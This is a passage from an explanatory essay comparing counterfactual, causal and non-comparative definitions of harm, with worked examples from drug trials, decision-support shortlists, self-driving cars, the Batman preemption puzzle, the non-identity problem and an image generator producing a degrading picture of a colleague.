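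Richens and colleagues prove that designers can't get the same result in every environment by the simpler method of giving a lower score to outcomes that look harmful. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Nearly all objectives used in machine learning are factual, including reward models that developers train on human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If there are at least two alternatives to the default and the actions' possible payoffs overlap, every factual objective will favor a strictly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains there.

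The risky treatment shows why. If only patients who would have died anyway have the allergy, the treatment's expected harm is 0. If only patients who would have recovered have it, the expected harm is 0.2. In both populations, 80% of patients recover. If a rival treatment has the same recovery rate and an expected harm of 0.1 in both populations, a factual objective has to rank the two treatments the same way in both, so it ranks them wrongly in one.

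The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not that they are common. Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm-penalized utility never favors a strictly harmful action in any environment. This second result is less impressive because the objective subtracts harm directly and the proof assumes the agent has the right causal model.

One test of the method used a published model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms is 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose would reduce harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

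That is a good trade-off in relative terms, but there was very little harm to begin with. The paper's formula and parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points, which is why λ has to be so large to make much difference. Utility in this example depends only on symptoms, so the drug's side effects count only if they affect symptoms.

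### What trials cannot show

The harm formula depends on what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which nobody can observe. A randomized trial shows how many patients recover with and without a treatment, but not which of the treated patients who died would have lived without it.

A trial of the risky treatment would show that 50% of patients recover without it and 80% recover with it. Given these figures, the harm could be anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway, to 0.2, if they would all have lived without it. Statisticians say the harm is not identifiable from the data, meaning that even an unlimited amount of such data would not determine it.

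The safe treatment has the same recovery rates, so a trial would give it the same range. The formula distinguished the two treatments only because Richens and colleagues specified how each one works. Their theorem about factual objectives and this objection to their measure both follow from the fact that two environments can produce identical statistics but different amounts of harm. An agent with a factual objective can't tell those environments apart, and neither can a harm-averse agent that learns only from those statistics.

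Richens and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the highest harm compatible with the data. This is cautious, but it would assign 0.2 to both treatments and lose the distinction that motivated the measure. Telling the treatments apart requires information beyond the trial results. For instance, a doctor who finds that the deaths came from allergic reactions has good evidence that the treatment caused them.

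The aripiprazole result also relies on an assumption of this kind. Part of the variation between patients has nothing to do with the drug, and the model assumes that this part would be the same for a given patient at any dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. If it varied independently from dose to dose, many more patients would seem to have done better without the drug. Trials that give each patient one dose can't show which assumption is right.

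In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a similar limit for outside observers of an AI agent. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and that observers can see its decisions and their results. Observers can then work out how much harm the agent expects a decision to cause only to within a range, because different internal models can lead to the same behavior.

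### The expert working alone

Sometimes a plausible assumption is enough to make harm measurable. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers the expert must choose from. A doctor might get a list of three possible diagnoses. Such lists can make experts more accurate on average, but they can also exclude the right answer. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong while using it.

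The baseline is therefore the human expert working unaided. Like an input baseline, it depends on the user, but on what the user can do rather than what they typed. Suppose two people look at the same blurry photograph of a bear, and the system offers both of them only "dog" and "cat". The first would have recognized the bear without the system, and the second would have guessed "dog" anyway. The system's input and output are the same in both cases, but it does harm only in the first.

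Straitouri and colleagues also reverse the comparison. Under the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, one would start with an expert who is using the system and ask how they would have done alone. They instead start with experts working alone and ask how those experts would have done with the system. They prefer this because they can estimate the harm before anyone deploys the system and possibly hurts someone.

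To estimate the harm, researchers assume that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. Under this assumption, the system causes harm exactly when an expert would be right alone but the list omits the right answer. Researchers can count such cases using only the experts' unaided answers. No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns the same expert facing the same case twice with everything else unchanged. A weaker assumption, that experts are at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list, can be tested. But it gives only a lower and an upper limit on the harm, and these were often far apart.

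The researchers tested their approach on noisy photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. One dataset contained 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Every system that narrowed the choice did some harm. There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy. On the noisiest photographs with a full set of results, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. Like the risky treatment, these systems help more people than they hurt, but they hurt some who would have been fine without them.

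An average can hide the harm a system causes. If a system corrects 10 of an expert's mistakes in every 100 cases and causes 3 new ones, a test of accuracy shows a net gain of 7, even though 3 patients would have been diagnosed correctly without it. Straitouri and colleagues count every wrong answer as equally harmful, so their measure would treat a missed cancer and a misnamed rash alike.

### Rankings that run in a circle

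Counting people this way causes problems when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. A doctor can give them no treatment, strong antibiotics with unpleasant side effects, or weak antibiotics without any. The table shows each outcome's chance and its value, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

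| Outcome | Value | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average value | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

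Suppose a doctor adopts a new treatment whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and the rest better off, so the doctor adopts them. Weak antibiotics then become available and leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than strong ones would, so the doctor switches. Both changes met the doctor's rule, but weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

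Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from puzzles about dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. They explain that the result arises because a headcount leaves out the size of each harm, so escaping death counts for no more than escaping some nausea.

They favor what they call interventionist harm, which counts a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. All three options here have an expected utility of 3.5, so none is harmful compared with any other. This definition can't produce a circle, because it gives each option a single number. A randomized trial can also estimate this kind of harm, since the estimate requires only the average result in each group.

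The ranking depends on the values someone assigns to the outcomes. If the six outcomes have the values 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank best and no treatment ranks worst. With the values 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud show both results and treat choosing the values as a separate problem.

Their definition averages over patients, so it can miss harm to some of them. In the example of the two treatments, the safe and risky treatments both have an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so neither counts as harmful. Yet in every 100 patients, the risky treatment kills 10 who would have lived without it. Anyone who thinks doctors are right to prefer the safe treatment needs a reason beyond expected utility.

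The circle also doesn't arise for the formula in *Counterfactual harm*, which accounts for how much each person loses. Suppose the doctor switches from one treatment to another only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm of switching. If switching from A to B and from B to C both pass this test, so does switching from A to C. This is because the gains in expected utility add up, and no patient can lose more in going straight from A to C than the sum of their losses at each step. The result holds for any λ of zero or more, as long as the doctor uses the same values and the same causal model throughout.

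The choice of default can still change which option ranks first. Suppose that a patient's outcome under one option is independent of their outcome under another, and that no treatment is the default. The expected harm is then about 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. With λ at 1, no treatment scores 3.5, weak antibiotics 2.81 and strong antibiotics 2.67. If strong antibiotics were the default, they would have no harm to subtract and would rank first with 3.5. The formula avoids the circle by favoring whichever option is already in place, so its ranking depends heavily on who chooses the default and why.

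Sawant and Stensrud's objection therefore works against counting how many people an option harms, a common way of using the counterfactual account, but not against the account itself. The difficulty of learning from trials is more serious because it affects both the count and the formula.

### The two pictures

To apply the account to the colleague, suppose the default is that the system produces no picture, and that nobody would have made one by other means. Suppose also that the colleague's well-being is 80 out of 100 if nobody else sees the picture and 30 if the user passes it around the office.

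If the user passes it around, the harm is 80 − 30 = 50, whichever request produced it. If the user deletes it at once, the harm is 0 in both cases. The counterfactual account gives the two requests the same score whenever the colleague's life goes the same way, whereas the input baseline gave them 0.7 and 0.

The request helps predict harm. A user who wanted an ordinary beach photo will probably delete the degrading one, while a user who asked for it probably intends to use it. Suppose the chance that the user shares the picture is 10% after the mild request and 90% after the harmful one. The expected harm is then 5 for the mild request and 45 for the harmful one. The input baseline gives the opposite order, because it counts only the picture from the mild request against the system, even though that picture is less likely to hurt anyone. Developers trying to prevent the most harm would start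 with the harmful requests, unless the mistake with the beach prompt happened more than nine times as often.

A designer has to apply the formula carefully here because the user and the victim are different people, whereas in the medical examples the patient receives both the benefits and the harms. If the designer let U stand for the combined well-being of the user and the colleague, a picture that lowered the colleague's well-being by 50 points and raised the user's by 60 would count as a benefit of 10, with no harm. To avoid this, the designer has to calculate harm for each person separately before adding anything up.

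The figures also depend on the assumption that there would have been no picture without the system. If the user would have got the same picture from another tool a minute later and still shared it, the colleague would have been no better off without the system. The harm then falls from 50 to 0, even though the colleague's week is just as bad.

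## Judging by what the system causes

The colleague whose loss falls to zero because another tool was available is in much the same position as Batman in a story by Ben Bradley, which Beckers and colleagues retell. Batman dies of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so the heart attack did him no harm according to both the but-for test and the counterfactual comparative account. That is hard to believe, since the heart attack killed him.

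This is another case of preemption, which can also happen with autonomous systems. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. There are two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would all have died anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

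On the causal account, what counts is what the event actually brought about, whatever was waiting behind it.

### What the event has to cause

Supporters of the account disagree about which states an event must cause to harm someone. Johansson and Risberg, drawing on work with Erik Carlson, object to each of the main answers.

If an act harms someone only when it puts them in a state that is bad in itself, as pain is, then painless murder would normally be harmless, because being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself.

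Or perhaps an act harms someone only if it causes a state worse than the one the person was in before. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up exactly as well off as he was before the drug, so this version implies that she did him no harm.

A more promising version says that a state is a harm for you if you would have been better off not being in it. On this version, the heart attack harmed Batman because it caused his death, and he would have been better off not being dead. It no longer matters what would have happened without the heart attack.

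Johansson and Risberg reply with a story in which a hundred fans of Batman queue to cure him of a disease, but only one gets to give him a pill. The first 99 have pills that would bring him to moderately good health, and the last has a slightly better pill. The first fan gives him hers. Given the queue, he could have ended up in a different state only by getting the better pill, so he would have been better off not being in the state she caused. This version therefore implies that she harmed him by curing him.

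Contrastive accounts of harm compare both the cause and the effect with an alternative. According to the philosopher Thomas Bontly, an event harms someone if and only if that event, rather than some other event, causes one state rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first state than in the second. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) gives nearly the same definition and uses an example to show why the alternative event matters. It seems wrong to say that sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it harmed Socrates, but right to say that sipping hemlock rather than wine harmed him.

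Northcott thinks there is no fact about whether an event harmed someone until we settle which alternatives we are comparing it with, though these are usually clear from context. We also have to choose which outcome we are interested in. In the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, an accident shatters the hero's legs and surgeons give him bionic ones that work better. Northcott says the accident harmed him if we are interested in how he was just afterwards, but benefited him if we include his life after the operation.

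But contrasts alone don't help with the Batman case. Northcott understands causation counterfactually, so the alternative event has to be one that would have led to the alternative outcome. Without the heart attack, Batman would still have died. To get the right answer, a causal account needs a definition of causation that goes beyond the but-for test.

### Keeping some facts fixed

Beckers and colleagues use a definition that Joseph Halpern, one of the three, developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. It defines actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. An event, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of an outcome, rather than some other outcome, if it meets three conditions:

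1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if we replace the event with the alternative and keep those facts as they actually were, we get the other outcome.
3. No part of the event is superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

If the set of facts is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test. The definition differs from that test only because it lets us keep some facts fixed.

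To apply it to Batman, let H stand for the heart attack and C for the cannonball hitting him, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three equations describe the rest of the story. His heart stops if he has a heart attack (S = H). The cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is still beating (K = C and not S). He dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him (D = S or K). The cannonball hits him in every row of the table (C = 1).

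| | Heart attack (H) | Heart stops (S) | Cannonball kills him (K) | Batman dies (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, keeping K at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the but-for test, and Batman still dies. In the third row we keep the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, and he lives, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death. We use the third row to remove the backup cause and see what the heart attack did, not to predict that a cannonball would hit a living man and leave him alive. The cannonball fails the same test because Batman is still dead when we set C to 0, whichever facts we keep.

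Beckers and colleagues then add a utility for each outcome and a default utility. An event harms a person if, for some alternative to it, two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- **H2.** The event, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than another outcome in which the person is better off.

The event *strictly* harms the person if a third condition also holds for that alternative:

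- **H3.** The person is no better off than they would have been if the alternative had happened, with no facts kept fixed.

Suppose being alive has a utility of 1, being dead has a utility of 0, and the default is 1. The heart attack then meets all three conditions. It meets H3 because Batman would have been dead either way, so the heart attack left him no better off.

H2 is Bontly's idea with a precise definition of causation. H1 is new, and Beckers and colleagues use it to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. H1 alone isn't enough, because the default may be impossible to achieve. If surgery can give a dying patient only temporary relief, the patient will still be below the default of good health after a successful operation. But nothing else the surgeon could have done would have been better, so H2 isn't met and the surgery does no harm.

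### The car and the fence

Harm and strict harm rarely differ. Beckers and colleagues illustrate how they can with a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The car could alert Bob, the driver, but its manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take control, and the car will crash in 8. So the system steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. His injuries would have been much worse if it had done nothing. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the obstacle if it had alerted him.

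Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default is 1.

| | Hits the fence | Hits the stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| The system does nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| The system does nothing, keeping fixed that the car doesn't hit the other one | No | No | 1 |
| The system alerts Bob, if he is right about his driving | No | No | 1 |

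Suppose first that the system has only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because the third row shows that steering into the fence caused Bob's injury rather than no injury. But H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have left Bob with 0. So the system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can say that the harm was justified, and the definitions imply that doing nothing would have strictly harmed him.

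If the model also includes the option of alerting Bob, the crash into the fence left him with 0.5 when an alert would have left him with 1, so H3 also holds and the system strictly harmed him. If Bob is wrong and would have reacted too slowly, an alert would have been no better than doing nothing, and the first verdict still applies. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right. Their model shows that the two sides disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option and about how fast he would have reacted, which an investigator could at least test.

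Carlson, Johansson and Risberg had judged that there was no harm in a case with essentially the same structure, and used it against some causal accounts. The distinction between harm and strict harm seems a good answer to them. The system caused Bob a real injury, but he would have been worse off if it had done nothing.

### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount. If an event rather than an alternative caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

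max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u is the utility and d the default. The total harm is the largest value that any alternative gives. Bob's harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. The default acts as a ceiling, so nobody suffers harm merely by missing out on something better than the default.

Beckers and colleagues apply this to the safe and risky treatments from *Counterfactual harm*, taking a cure as the default. The risky treatment now harms all 20 patients it kills in every 100, including those who would have died anyway, because it killed them before the disease could. The safe treatment had an expected harm of zero under the counterfactual formula. If the two treatments work independently, it now harms the 16 patients in every 100 who die after taking it but would have survived with the risky one.

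The figure for the risky treatment is plausible, since the treatment did kill those patients. The figure for the safe treatment is harder to defend. Richens and colleagues object that every patient does at least as well with it as with no treatment, and that doctors would normally call it less effective for the 16 patients rather than harmful. The formula would also count the safe treatment as harming nobody if the risky one didn't exist, so a company could make a rival's drug count as harmful by inventing one that works for different patients.

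*Quantifying Harm* also deals with cases where an event might harm many people. In one example, a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Beckers and colleagues give a fast trip a utility of 1, a slow one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. Expected utility is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet most people in the example still prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by giving very small probabilities a weight of zero when calculating expected harm. That may describe how drivers think, but it is a doubtful guide for a manufacturer, who can expect one extra death for every two million trips at the higher speed. *Quantifying Harm* also proposes adding a penalty when a policy's harms fall disproportionately on an identifiable group, so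 that a sum over the whole population doesn't hide them.

### Which facts to keep

The definition counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on that event when at least one set of facts is held fixed. Richens and colleagues argue that this is too broad, and that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and a second will shoot if the officer doesn't try. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we imagine a rescue attempt but hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier lives, so the officer's decision is an actual cause of the soldier's death. The second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier, so the default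 has to be higher than the utility of being dead. The definition then implies that the officer also harmed the soldier, and even that this was strict harm, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

One of Northcott's examples raises the same difficulty. A departing hotel guest returns an unused coupon for a free drink, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who falls ill from the drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons and would otherwise have given him one of those. People typically say that the first guest did not harm the second. Yet the equations are the same as in the Batman case, with the returned coupon in place of the heart attack and the other coupons in place of the cannonball. If the first guest hadn't returned the coupon, and we hold fixed that the receptionist didn't hand over another one, the new guest would have stayed well. With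 good health as the default, the definition therefore implies that returning the coupon harmed him.

People do see harm in Matthew Hanser's story of a loan shark who breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs would have, even though the structure is the same. Northcott concludes instead that our judgments about preemption depend on how the story is told, so it is too early to reject the counterfactual account because of them. This warning is fair. It doesn't make the verdict about Batman any easier to accept, but it does mean that our judgments can't depend on the equations alone.

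Richens and colleagues handle preemption by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. If the default is that Alice doesn't rob him, their formula ordinarily gives zero harm, because Eve would have robbed him instead. But an analyst can ignore the path from Alice's robbery to Eve's decision, so that Eve still doesn't rob Bob in the comparison. The formula then gives the direct harm of Alice's robbery, which is Bob's whole loss. For the self-driving car, the direct harm of hitting the fence is 0.5, and the total harm compared with doing nothing is 0. This distinction is much like the one between harm and strict harm.

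Beckers and colleagues reply that Richens and colleagues never explain how to choose the paths, which leaves modelers free to get the results they want. Richens and colleagues answer that the path is part of the question, just as researchers must choose a comparison group before measuring a drug's effect. They use two stories to show why a single rule doesn't work. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice can't stop Eve from torturing Bob to death, so she shoots him to make his death painless. The same equations describe both stories, but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting.

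They use the total harm in the second story because Alice fired in order to prevent the torture. This makes the amount of harm depend on her motive. It seems better to say that both acts did direct harm and both left Bob better off than he would have been otherwise, and to leave Alice's motives to a judgment about blame. Still, Beckers and colleagues are right that someone has to choose the paths, and the drowning soldier example shows that their own rule of accepting any set of facts isn't safe either.

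Another counterexample targets the default utility. Alice steals money from Bob, who had $1, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with the $1 he expected to have, which isn't below the default, so H1 fails and the theft did him no harm by this definition. Northcott's treatment of the bionic man suggests measuring Bob's position before Eve's gift, but that adds another choice for the modeler to make.

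### Which variables to include

Such choices can decide the verdict before anyone applies the definition. Suppose we describe Batman's death using only the heart attack (H), the cannonball (C) and the death (D), with the equation D = H or C. This description leaves out the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, so we can't hold that fact fixed. The heart attack alone then fails the test, which is the verdict the causal account was supposed to avoid.

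The range of options matters as much as the list of variables. In a case from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the model allows only two options, leaving Betty in the river or rescuing her and breaking her arm, the rescue did no harm. If it also includes a rescue that doesn't break her arm, the verdict depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues accept this and don't expect there to be one correct model. They argue that people can't debate the verdict properly until they make the causal structure explicit. That is a good reason to write models down, but a manufacturer who leaves out the option of alerting the driver will still get a more favorable result.

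Deciding whether an event caused harm under this definition can also take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

The underlying definition of causation is also still open to revision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses the version that Beckers and colleagues adopted, but Beckers proposes a new one in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). Under the new definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitably simplified model that leaves out the backup. The main question then becomes how to simplify the model.

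Some formulas based on the causal account also lose what made it attractive. Bellot and colleagues define a "causal harm gap" for an AI agent's own model of the world. The gap measures how likely another decision would have been to lead to a harmful outcome in situations where a baseline decision led to a harmless one. The formula keeps no intermediate facts fixed. If not having a heart attack were the baseline, Batman's case wouldn't count, because he would have died on that baseline too.

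### Two recent alternatives

Zhou defends a version of the causal account with a historical baseline, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. Batman was alive before the heart attack caused his death, so the heart attack harmed him. The account also explains why the reimbursed theft harmed Bob, since Alice made him poorer than he had been, whatever Eve did later. It doesn't require choosing a default utility or deciding what else might have happened.

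Zhou relies on ordinary causal judgments rather than a particular theory of causation. This avoids the false alarms about the officer and the hotel guest, but only because a person makes the judgment that the formula got wrong.

The boy whose mother stops his recovery is a counterexample to this account. Northcott has a similar one, in which someone prevents a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are no worse off than before, but you are now permanently blind when you could have regained your sight. Zhou argues that the historical baseline can survive the objections people have thought fatal to it. Even so, the baseline fits losses much more naturally than missed recoveries, and the mother's drug looks like as clear a case of harm as any.

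On Johansson and Risberg's negative-influence account, an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. They give up on defining harm through counterfactuals or causes, and they don't analyze "adversely affects" further because they think we already understand it well enough. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if some other disaster would have done as much damage. Likewise, the heart attack adversely affected Batman, while the fan with the pill did him good.

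Another example involves an essentially omniscient being who forms the belief that Robin is in pain. If the being hadn't formed this belief, Robin wouldn't have been in pain, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that the belief harms him. This argument runs backwards from the belief to the pain, which Lewis's test normally forbids. But because the being can't be wrong, there is no way to change the belief and keep the pain. On the negative-influence account, the belief doesn't harm Robin, because it doesn't affect him at all.

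The account also covers influence that isn't causal. Johansson and Risberg point out that a mediocre reciter makes a poetry reading worse without, strictly speaking, causing it to be worse, because the recital is part of what makes the reading good or bad. Similarly, if people's respect is part of a good life, losing it might make life worse for the colleague who never learns about the picture, even without causing them any pain.

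Critics are likely to call the account circular or too obvious to be useful. Johansson and Risberg concede that it may be less illuminating than its rivals but maintain that it is still informative. It works well as a check on other definitions, since it explains why the verdict about the fan is wrong. It is much less useful to an engineer, who has to specify which effects a machine should treat as adverse and has no definition to work from.

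### The colleague's picture

The system causes the degrading picture after both requests, since it could have refused either one.

Causing the picture isn't yet causing harm, however. As before, the colleague's well-being is 80 if nobody else sees the picture and 30 if the user shares it, and the default is 80. If the user deletes the picture, the colleague stays at the default and H1 fails. If the user shares it, the system's output, rather than a refusal, caused the colleague's well-being to be 30 rather than 80, so the harm is 50 after either request.

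So far this agrees with the counterfactual account. The two accounts differ if another tool would have supplied the same picture a minute later, the case where the counterfactual harm was 0. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* lets us keep fixed that the other tool didn't make the picture, just as we kept fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, so the harm is still 50.

Under the definition, a system that tones down a request still causes harm if its output leaves someone worse off than a refusal would have. Suppose full compliance would have left the colleague at 30, and the system instead returns a milder but still degrading picture that leaves the colleague at 50. A refusal would have left the colleague at 80, so the system caused a harm of 80 − 50 = 30. By the input baseline, it reduced the harm. Johansson and Risberg have a parallel case in which the Joker sprays tear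 gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Beckers and colleagues say that the Joker harmed Batman, because he could have left Batman alone.

These figures don't measure how much of the blame belongs to the system. When the user shares the original picture, three things are each an actual cause of the colleague's loss: the request, the system's compliance and the user's decision to share the picture. The formula assigns a harm of 50 to each, although the colleague loses only 50 in total.

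## Judging the harmful condition without any comparison

The figure of 50 in the causal account is the difference between where a refusal would have left the colleague (80) and where sharing the picture left them (30). On the non-comparative account, if the picture goes round the office and the colleague spends the week feeling humiliated, the humiliation is the harm. We can tell that without knowing how the colleague felt the day before or what the week would have been like without the picture.

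The account needs some way of telling harmful conditions from merely unwelcome ones, and its defenders disagree about what that is.

In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) judges whether a condition is harmful by how it relates to the person's will. Rabenberg (2015) quotes her in *Harm* as saying that a harmful condition is foreign enough to a person to create "a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and one's will". A degrading picture circulating at work is a good candidate, since it puts the colleague in a position they never chose and can't easily get out of.

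Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, says you harm someone if you cause them "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". Harman treats these states as bad in themselves, and suggests that each is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of the species. This is still a comparison, but with a fixed standard rather than with the person's own past or alternatives. Shiffrin thinks the list focuses too much on health. She says it doesn't capture what is harmful about rape, and that many harms don't affect a person's health at all. The colleague's distress would count as mental discomfort, but a ruined reputation is not on the list.

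De Villiers-Botha argues in *Harm as negative prudential value* that whether something harms a person depends on that person's own values. To suffer harm is "to be subjected to something that holds negative prudential value for one", where prudential value means value for that person. Someone who objects to eating animal products is therefore harmed by a delicious meal that secretly contains some. The final version of the account requires the disvalue to be significant. The person may disvalue the thing while knowing about it, may come to disvalue it after finding out later, or would disvalue it if they knew about it and were able to judge.

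Gardner's discussion left open whether the colleague suffers harm if they never learn of the picture. Under the third condition, they do if they would mind a great deal on finding out. The condition seems to cover even a picture that the user deletes at once, because many people would mind that someone had made it. It relies on a counterfactual about what the colleague would think of their situation, whereas the counterfactual comparative account relies on one about what their situation would otherwise have been.

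### Why give up comparison?

Shiffrin argues that we have stronger moral reasons to prevent or relieve harm than to provide benefits of a similar size, and often even larger ones. Yet the two ought to matter equally if harm is just a move down and benefit a move up.

Shiffrin supports this with cases in which someone is injured in order to benefit them. It seems fine to break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save them from something worse, but wrong to break a healthy person's arm without consent in an operation that will give them some great advantage, even if they are better off overall. She adds that the second patient could be glad of the result and still be entitled to compensation, while the first could not reasonably ask for any.

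The best-known case of this kind comes from a 1999 paper by Shiffrin. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island, who already live comfortably. He can't contact them, so he flies over and drops gold ingots. He tries not to hit anyone, but one ingot breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and agrees that he is better off overall. Shiffrin holds that the rich man still harmed him, and that the gold does not justify the injury the way saving his life would have.

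The formula in *Counterfactual harm* can't produce this verdict as it stands. The islander's overall well-being went up, so there is no harm for λ to multiply, however averse to harm the designer makes the system. A defender of comparison can still say that the broken arm was a harm in one respect, because the arm would have been intact without the ingot. The case therefore shows that adding up a person's gains and losses can hide an injury, not that harm involves no comparison. Someone who keeps the comparison needs a separate rule about when a gain can make up for an injury.

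Not everyone accepts that harms have this priority, either. In *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, Bradley (2012) argues that a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting is hard to defend.

### The blind child

The stronger reason for giving up comparison is the non-identity problem, which arose earlier with Parfit's 14-year-old mother. In Harman's version, which leaves out the mother's age and parenting skills, a woman conceives while she has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives blind. If she had waited three months, she would have conceived a different child, who would have been able to see.

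Most people think she acted wrongly because of what she did to her child. But his life is worth living and, like the son in Parfit's example, he would not have been better off if she had waited. If harming someone requires making them worse off, she hasn't harmed him, and it is hard to say why her decision was wrong.

Harman's solution begins with the child's blindness, which is on her list of bad states. The blindness would not have occurred without the mother's decision, and Harman takes that to be enough for the mother to have caused it. So the mother harmed her child, and there was a strong moral reason against what she did.

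The good things in his life might still outweigh that reason. Harman thinks they don't in this case, because if the woman had waited, another child would have enjoyed much the same good things. They gave her no reason to conceive now rather than later, so nothing counted against waiting. This step compares two options, but only after Harman has established that there was harm.

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, applies similar reasoning to a lax policy on radioactive waste. The policy changes which jobs exist and who meets whom, and so eventually which people are born. Those who later fall ill from the waste can't complain that a stricter policy would have left them better off, because they would not have been born under one, but the lax policy still made them ill.

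The case is harder if the woman's condition is permanent and any child of hers would be deaf. No other child would get the benefits if she refrained, so they now count in favor of having the child. Harman proposes that some harms, such as a year of agony in an otherwise good life, are too bad for any benefit to justify, while the ordinary troubles of life are not. She suggests that people disagree about deafness because they draw the line in different places. Her view implies that all parents harm their children, since they cause the bad parts of their children's lives as well as the good. Harman accepts this and says that ordinary parents do so permissibly.

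Even on this view, comparison affects how serious a harm is. Harman thinks that deafening a child who can hear is worse than conceiving a deaf one, because it also deprives the child of a life with hearing. She therefore disagrees with Parfit about two medical programs that would each prevent 1,000 cases of a disability. One would treat pregnant women, and the other would screen women before conception so that they could wait and have different children. Parfit thinks it makes no difference which we choose. Harman would choose to treat pregnant women, because that spares particular people a disability they would otherwise have had.

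### Death, lost goods and partial cures

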